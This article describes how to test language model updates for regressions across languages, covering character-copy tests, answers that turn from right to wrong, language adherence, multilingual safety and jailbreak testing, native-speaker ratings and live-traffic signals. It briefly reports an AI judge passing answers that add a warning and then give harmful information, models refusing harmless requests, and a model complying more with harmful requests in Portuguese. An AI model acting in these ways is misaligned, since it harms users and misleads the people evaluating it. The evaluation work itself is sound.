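In the easiest test, the developer asks the model to return a known text unchanged, and a program compares the result with the original character by character. For Turkish, the text could be "AJet’in dışı", which contains ı, ş and a curly apostrophe. The developer repeats the test in every output mode, such as plain text, text streamed as the model writes, JSON and function calls. If "dışı" comes back as "d谋艧谋", the program reports an error, and nobody running the test needs to know Turkish.

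Unicode can represent é as one character (U+00E9) or as a plain e followed by a separate accent (U+0065 and U+0301). The difference is harmless because both look the same on the screen, so the program has to convert the two texts to the same form before comparing them.

The choice of text matters more than the number of requests. Asking GPT-4.1 simply to copy text would rarely have revealed the extra zeros in its output, because the model usually wrote letters directly. If it wrote a faulty escape sequence in 2% of requests, a developer would need about 150 requests for a 95% chance of seeing one. If the developer had asked for escape sequences, as Xiao did, a single request in JSON mode would have been enough. The test texts should therefore contain escape sequences as well as ordinary letters.

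After a tokenizer change, the texts should also include the longest new tokens in each language, such as the Chinese phrases that GPT-4o often failed to use. A program can prompt the model for a sentence containing each token and check that the token appears.

A developer can also test the server software without the model by feeding it a fixed list of tokens and comparing the output with the expected text. This test involves no randomness, so one wrong character proves that the software has a fault. If this test passes and the copying test fails, the cause is probably the model or the code that picks its tokens. Google could have used the two tests to trace the source of the garbled Turkish.

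### Answers that turn from right to wrong

To find lost knowledge, a developer gives the old and new versions the same questions and counts the negative flips in each language. Researchers calculate the rate in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image recognition, divides the flips by all questions in the test, while Sheng and Lu divide them by the questions the old version got right. With invented figures for 100 questions, the choice changes which language seems to have suffered more:

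| Language | Right in the old version | Turned wrong | Share of all questions | Share of old right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80 | 12 | 12% | 15% |
| Swahili | 40 | 10 | 10% | 25% |

The second rate is fairer for comparing languages, because a language with few right answers has few to lose.

Small updates need this count too. *MUSCLE* (2024), a study of language model updates, found more negative flips when the new version was only slightly better than the old one.

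A model may answer the same question differently each time, so some flips are just noise. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, put 2,000 English exam questions to Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 ten times each. He adapted an index that clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has changed by more than the measurement error:

index = (p_new − p_old) / S

Here p_old and p_new are the shares of right answers to one question, and S is the standard error of the difference, which he estimated at 0.085 for this pair of models. A change counts if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96. A drop from eight right answers out of ten to four gives an index of −4.7, which counts, while a drop from eight to seven gives −1.2, which doesn't.

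The average score rose by only 1.6 points, although performance improved on 11.0% of the questions and worsened on 10.3%. Llama 3.1 did worse in physics and better in law, economics and psychology. A single run at temperature zero missed 42% of the questions where the index showed a change, and 25% of the questions the run flagged showed no change.

Those percentages are less certain than they look. For a question that both versions get right half the time, the standard error of the difference is about 0.22, much more than 0.085. A rise from five right answers to seven would count as a change, although it could easily be due to chance. Cacioli describes the index as an approximation. His advice to repeat each question about three times for good reliability over the whole test is still sensible.

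### The language of the answer

Programs such as fastText estimate which language a text is in. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) checks answers at three levels. It uses Unicode to find the script of each token, and fastText to identify the language of each line and of the whole answer. Suppose a Korean answer has nine lines in Korean and one in English, and one of the Korean lines contains a stray Thai letter. The token check finds the Thai letter and the line check finds the English line, but the check of the whole answer finds nothing wrong.

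A developer needs this test because a model can answer correctly without ever using the requested language. Li and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B in Swedish, a language not in their own training data. The model solved 94.3% of the mathematics problems at least once in 16 attempts, but never with its reasoning in Swedish.

A simple count of stray characters can reveal a change between versions. *Language Confusion Gate* reports how often Chinese or Japanese characters appear in models' translations into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew and Thai. They appeared in 0.14% of answers from DeepSeek V3-0324, a version from March 2025, and in 0.67% of answers from V3.1. The published percentages suggest about 2,800 answers per model, which would mean roughly 4 affected answers from the earlier version and 19 from the later one. If both versions had the same true rate, a difference that large would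 occur about 0.3% of the time.

The paper doesn't mention 极, so the stray characters may have been different. But if DeepSeek had run a test like this before releasing V3.1, it would probably have had reason to look further.

### Harmful and harmless requests

To test safety, the developer sends both versions the same harmful requests in each language, and also sends harmless ones to detect a model that refuses everything. Hawkins and colleagues have published their corrected translations of SORRY-Bench, so a developer can start with 440 harmful requests in nine languages.

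Government institutes that test AI have built another such test through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes their first joint trial, which the United States, Britain and Singapore led. The trial included tests of mathematics, reading and general knowledge on Llama 3.1 405B, according to a summary by the Korea AI Safety Institute. It showed that multilingual testing was possible but that the institutes needed to agree on methods.

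The second exercise tested safety. The Singapore AI Safety Institute announced it in February 2025 in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes the aim as a shared way to test models in many languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues report the full results in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026).

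The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts that native speakers had checked. Human raters judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Most other languages scored slightly lower than English, usually by no more than 10 to 15 points. Resistance to jailbreaks was weakest, with only about half the answers acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Swahili for at least one model. English did worse than other languages on privacy, so testers can't assume that English is always the safest.

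A language model also judged the answers, and it disagreed with the human judges on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 6.7% in Korean. In the most common disagreement, the answer began with a warning and then gave harmful information, and the judging model accepted it. If an update taught a model to add warnings without withholding anything, a developer who used this judge to compare versions might conclude that the model had become safer.

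Vij and colleagues mostly used a single run per language and had few raters. They compared languages at one point in time, so they could find gaps between languages but not regressions. The institutes have published the prompts, so developers can run them on two versions of a model. But published prompts can end up in training data, so a developer also needs some private ones.

Translated requests can also fail to test what they were written to test. One prompt in the Cantonese test concerned copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The raters applied Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired in 2016, so the model had no reason to refuse. Someone writing directly in Cantonese for users in a particular country could have chosen a work still under copyright there.

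*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends requests written by native speakers for this reason. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The brief also advises developers to check the judge in every language, report results by language and test the model separately from the finished product. A separate filter in the product may block a harmful answer in English but miss it in Telugu, even if the model behaves the same way in both.

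The brief acknowledges that safety training outside English is rare and covers only a few languages with a lot of available text. It also mentions the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026, which recognize the need for tests in under-represented languages. The brief gives no results from developers' own tests, so outsiders can't tell how many developers follow its advice.

### Ratings by native speakers

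Native speakers can judge whether a letter to a landlord sounds natural or a joke works. They should see the old and new answers side by side in random order, without knowing which is which. About 300 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a preference of 58% to 42%. Cohere's Japanese test used 150 prompts, too few to reliably distinguish a preference of that size from chance.

Raters should also mark misspellings and foreign words, since programs miss many of these. Vij and colleagues report that models mixed Malay and Cantonese with similar languages. A Cantonese speaker easily recognizes written Mandarin, but a program that checks only the script can't tell the two apart.

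Human raters also make mistakes, and some in the joint exercise changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. At least two people should therefore rate some of the same pairs, and the developer should report how often they disagree.

### Signals from live traffic

Tests before release can't catch a fault that starts afterwards, like the one that put Thai words into Claude's answers. Besides running tests on the live servers, as Anthropic plans to do, a developer can have a program count signs of trouble in users' conversations:

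| Signal | Possible fault | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A script that doesn't fit the conversation | A wrong token or text encoding | A translation or a foreign name |
| � or invisible control characters | Broken characters | The user pasted damaged text |
| An answer in another language | Poor language adherence | A language lesson |
| The same request sent again | Any obvious fault | The user wants another version |
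| A thumbs-down | Any fault the user notices | The user dislikes a correct answer |

Each language needs its own baseline. Suppose English speakers give a thumbs-down to 2% of answers and Thai speakers to 0.5%. If the developer sets one alarm at 2.5% for all languages, the Thai rate can triple without setting it off. With 2,000 Thai answers a day, the normal count would be 10 thumbs-downs, give or take about 3. A separate Thai alarm at 20 would seldom go off by chance but would detect a tripling to 30.

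The program should also record the output mode and hardware type. A rise in Thai characters only on TPUs would have pointed Anthropic's engineers towards the faulty configuration.

Retries are a useful signal because users dislike getting the wrong language. *OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) asked native speakers how they would react if a model answered prompts mixing Korean and English in the wrong language. For over 92% of the prompts, they said they would at least specify the language in later requests, and in the worst cases they would reject the answer and ask again. A program can look for follow-up messages such as "in Korean, please".

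A retry may fail for the same reason as the first attempt. When Anthropic sent some Claude requests to the wrong servers, those users' later requests were likely to go to the same servers. The program should therefore count repeated retries and not assume that a user who stops asking has received a good answer.

Developers often release an update to a small "canary" group first, but the group may include too few speakers of a language to reveal a fault in it. If a service gives a million answers a day, 1% of them in Finnish, a random 1% canary produces 100 Finnish answers a day. Collecting the 3,000 needed to catch a one-in-1,000 fault reliably would take 30 days. Sending 20% of Finnish traffic to the new version would cut this to a day and a half, but would expose many more Finnish users to any fault.

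None of these signals directly shows that an answer has become wrong. Sheng and Lu tried to predict negative flips from information available while the model runs, such as its confidence or how far its probabilities differ from the old version's. On multiple-choice questions from one exam, the new model's confidence separated flips from other answers with a score of 0.82 to 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This analysis included only questions the old model had got right, and a developer can't tell which those are in live traffic. When all questions were included, the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63.

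Sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, in only one of the three examples discussed. The old model corrected some wrong answers but also replaced some right answers with wrong ones. No signal worked best for every task or update, and the tests were in English, so developers still need questions with known answers in every language.

### False alarms from legitimate mixing

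If someone asks in English how to say hello in Thai, สวัสดี is the right answer. A program that reports every Thai character in English conversations would count this as an error. It could ignore scripts that appear in the prompt, but this prompt contains no Thai characters, so the program would also have to recognize the name of the language.

People who mix languages often don't say which one they want. Oh and colleagues examined 335 real conversations in Korean and English and found that only about 13% of the users specified one. A person who asks in Korean for a summary of an English article probably wants it in Korean. If they ask for corrections to an English letter, the letter should stay in English, although a comment above it may be in Korean. The researchers had GPT-4o separate such comments from the requested text, and found five errors when they checked 652 answers by hand.

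Names, technical terms and code cause more false alarms. *TLPO* treats English as neutral in one of its settings, because English abbreviations and terms are common in other languages. This rule prevents many false alarms, but it also accepts an all-English answer to an Arabic question, so the developer would also have to check the main language of the whole answer.

Before release, developers can avoid much of the problem by choosing suitable prompts. *Language Confusion Gate*, for example, counts stray Latin letters only in translations whose reference versions contain none. On live traffic, comparing against a baseline helps, because translation requests and foreign names normally occur at a fairly steady rate. A language school that starts using the service may still cause a false alarm by raising that rate.

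A developer could also block unwanted scripts while the model writes. The filter in *Language Confusion Gate* reduced the share of Qwen3-8B's translations with stray Chinese or Japanese characters from 4.5% to 0.1%. On texts where Latin letters can be appropriate, it also reduced the share of answers containing them from 46.3% to 25.9%, and some of the removed words were probably legitimate. A developer who uses such a filter should count how often it intervenes, because otherwise the filter could hide a regression in the model.

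### A plan for 240 combinations

Suppose a service supports 20 languages, four output modes and three types of hardware. Each language then has 12 combinations of mode and hardware, which makes 240 in all. Native speakers can't rate 300 pairs of answers for each combination, because at five minutes per pair this would take 6,000 hours.

Most of the work doesn't need people. Sending 25 known texts through all 240 combinations takes 6,000 short requests. At Claude Opus 4.7's prices, these would cost about $18 in total if each used 100 input tokens and 100 output tokens. The other tests mainly examine the model's knowledge and behaviour, so the developer can run them once per language and repeat a small sample on the other hardware.

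| Check | Coverage | Amount | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known texts | All 240 combinations | 6,000 requests | A program |
| Right answers turned wrong | 20 languages | 60,000 answers (500 questions, three attempts, two versions) | A program |
| Language of the answer | 20 languages | Written answers from the other tests | A program |
| Harmful and harmless requests | 20 languages | 21,600 answers (440 harmful and 100 harmless requests, two versions) | A language model, with people checking 4,000 |
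| Open-ended writing | 7 languages per release | 2,100 pairs, or 175 hours | Native speakers |

The seven languages in the last row could come from groups based on script and the amount of available text:

| Group | Languages |
|---|---|
| Latin script, much text | English, German, Portuguese, Spanish |
| Latin script, less text | Finnish, Hausa, Swahili, Turkish, Vietnamese |
| Cyrillic | Russian, Ukrainian |
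| East Asian scripts | Chinese, Japanese, Korean |
| Arabic script | Arabic, Urdu |
| Indian scripts | Bengali, Hindi, Telugu |
| Thai script | Thai |

If native speakers rate one language from each group per release, and the developer rotates the languages, every language is rated within five releases.

Grouping languages is risky for the other checks. Japanese and Korean would share a group, yet the judge in the joint exercise disagreed with people almost three times as often in Japanese as in Korean. A letter such as the Ukrainian ґ can break even when other Cyrillic letters still work. The developer should therefore run the automatic tests in all 20 languages.

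The Frontier Model Forum proposes three tiers, with full tests for priority languages, basic tests for others and a minimum level of safety for low-resource languages. It recommends testing jailbreaks in more languages, because an attacker can use any language, even one with few ordinary users.

### What each check would have caught

The faults described earlier show where each check is useful, but a developer would not have known in advance which letters or requests to include.

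| Check | Would probably have caught | Would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Known texts | GPT-4 Turbo's wrong Chinese characters; GPT-4.1's extra zeros, if the texts included escape sequences; Gemini's garbled Turkish | Gemma 3 1B's greater compliance in Portuguese |
| Right answers turned wrong | Qwen3-4B's losses in hard mathematics after training on puzzles | A Thai word in an otherwise correct answer from Claude |
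| Language of the answer | Qwen3-4B's return to English reasoning when training rewarded only correctness | GPT-4 Turbo's wrong Chinese characters, which were still Chinese |
| Harmful and harmless requests | Gemma 3 1B's greater compliance in Portuguese; Qwen3 0.6B's failure to answer harmless requests | Gemini's garbled Turkish |
| Native speakers | The weaker Japanese of Cohere's compressed model, with enough prompts | Claude's Thai words, if they were rare or began after the test |
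| Live signals | Claude's Thai words; Gemini's garbled Turkish; many of DeepSeek V3.1's stray characters in English | Gemma 3 1B's greater compliance in Portuguese |

The last entry concerns a research model, but the same problem would arise in a commercial one. Someone who gets help with a crime has no reason to retry or press the thumbs-down button. Live signals therefore can't replace a safety test in Portuguese.

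### Samples, privacy and delay

With 500 questions per language, a developer could reliably detect a drop of about seven points from a score of 80%, but could easily miss a drop of three. Testing many languages also produces false alarms. If the plan involves 80 statistical comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the developer should expect about four false alarms even when nothing has changed. Repeating the flagged tests with new questions would reduce the expected number to 0.2, but it would take longer and would dismiss some real regressions that were only just large enough to detect the first time.

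A program can record that the replacement character (�) has become more common in Hindi without storing any conversation, but privacy rules may keep engineers from reading the damaged answers to find the cause. Anthropic says it will build tools for investigating user feedback without sacrificing privacy. Translating safety tests also creates a confidentiality risk, because translators and outside translation services may see dangerous technical details in the prompts.

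Human ratings also delay releases. Seven people working in parallel, one for each language, would each need 25 hours, which is more than three working days. A developer could collect these ratings only when the weights or tokenizer change, and run the known texts after every change to the servers.

Delaying an update can also harm users, because the update may contain repairs. If OpenAI had spent another week testing its January 2024 release, people using GPT-4 Turbo in Portuguese would have seen broken letters for another week. When an update fixes one language and damages another, the developer can release it and keep the old version available, so that customers can choose the version that works in their language.
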